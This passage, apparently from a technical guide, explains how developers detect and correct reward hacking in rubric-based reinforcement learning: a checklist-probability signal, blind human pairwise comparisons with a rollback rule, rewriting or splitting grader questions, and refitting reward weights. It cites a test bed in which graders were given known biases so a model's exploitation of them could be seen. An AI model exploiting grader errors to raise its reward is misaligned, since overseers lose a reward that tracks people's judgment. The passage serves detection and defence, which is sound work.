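If a stronger grader is too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a measure that uses only the model being trained. The model writes responses with the checklist in its prompt, and the developer compares the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the checklist. The difference shrinks while the model is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' score. But the measure can't reveal a problem that the checklist omits. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting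 Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for such warning methods. They gave a grader known biases so that they could tell when a model began to exploit them.

Only people can check whether the reward still matches people's judgment. Every hundred steps or so, the developer can show labellers 50 pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version, without showing them the signals or the criteria. If the labellers had no preference, a given version would win 32 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. If the earlier version clearly wins but the current model gets the higher reward, the developer should stop training and return to the earlier version.

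The next step depends on the cause, which yes-or-no labels on the new responses can reveal. If a grader gives credit for things that aren't there, its question needs rewriting. A question with two parts should be split into two questions, with their scores multiplied so that a response that satisfies only one part doesn't earn half the credit. MetaRubric accepts a new wording only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

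If the graders are right but people dislike the result, the developer should refit the weights. This means collecting comparisons between the current model's responses, adding them to the old ones, and keeping the original scaling constants. Without the old comparisons, the model could drift back to faults that the first fit corrected. The developer should also collect new held-out pairs and repeat the checks, because training will now exploit errors in the new weights. If people still prefer the earlier version after a refit, the signals probably don't measure whatever is getting worse, and the labellers' written reasons are the best place to look for the missing signal.
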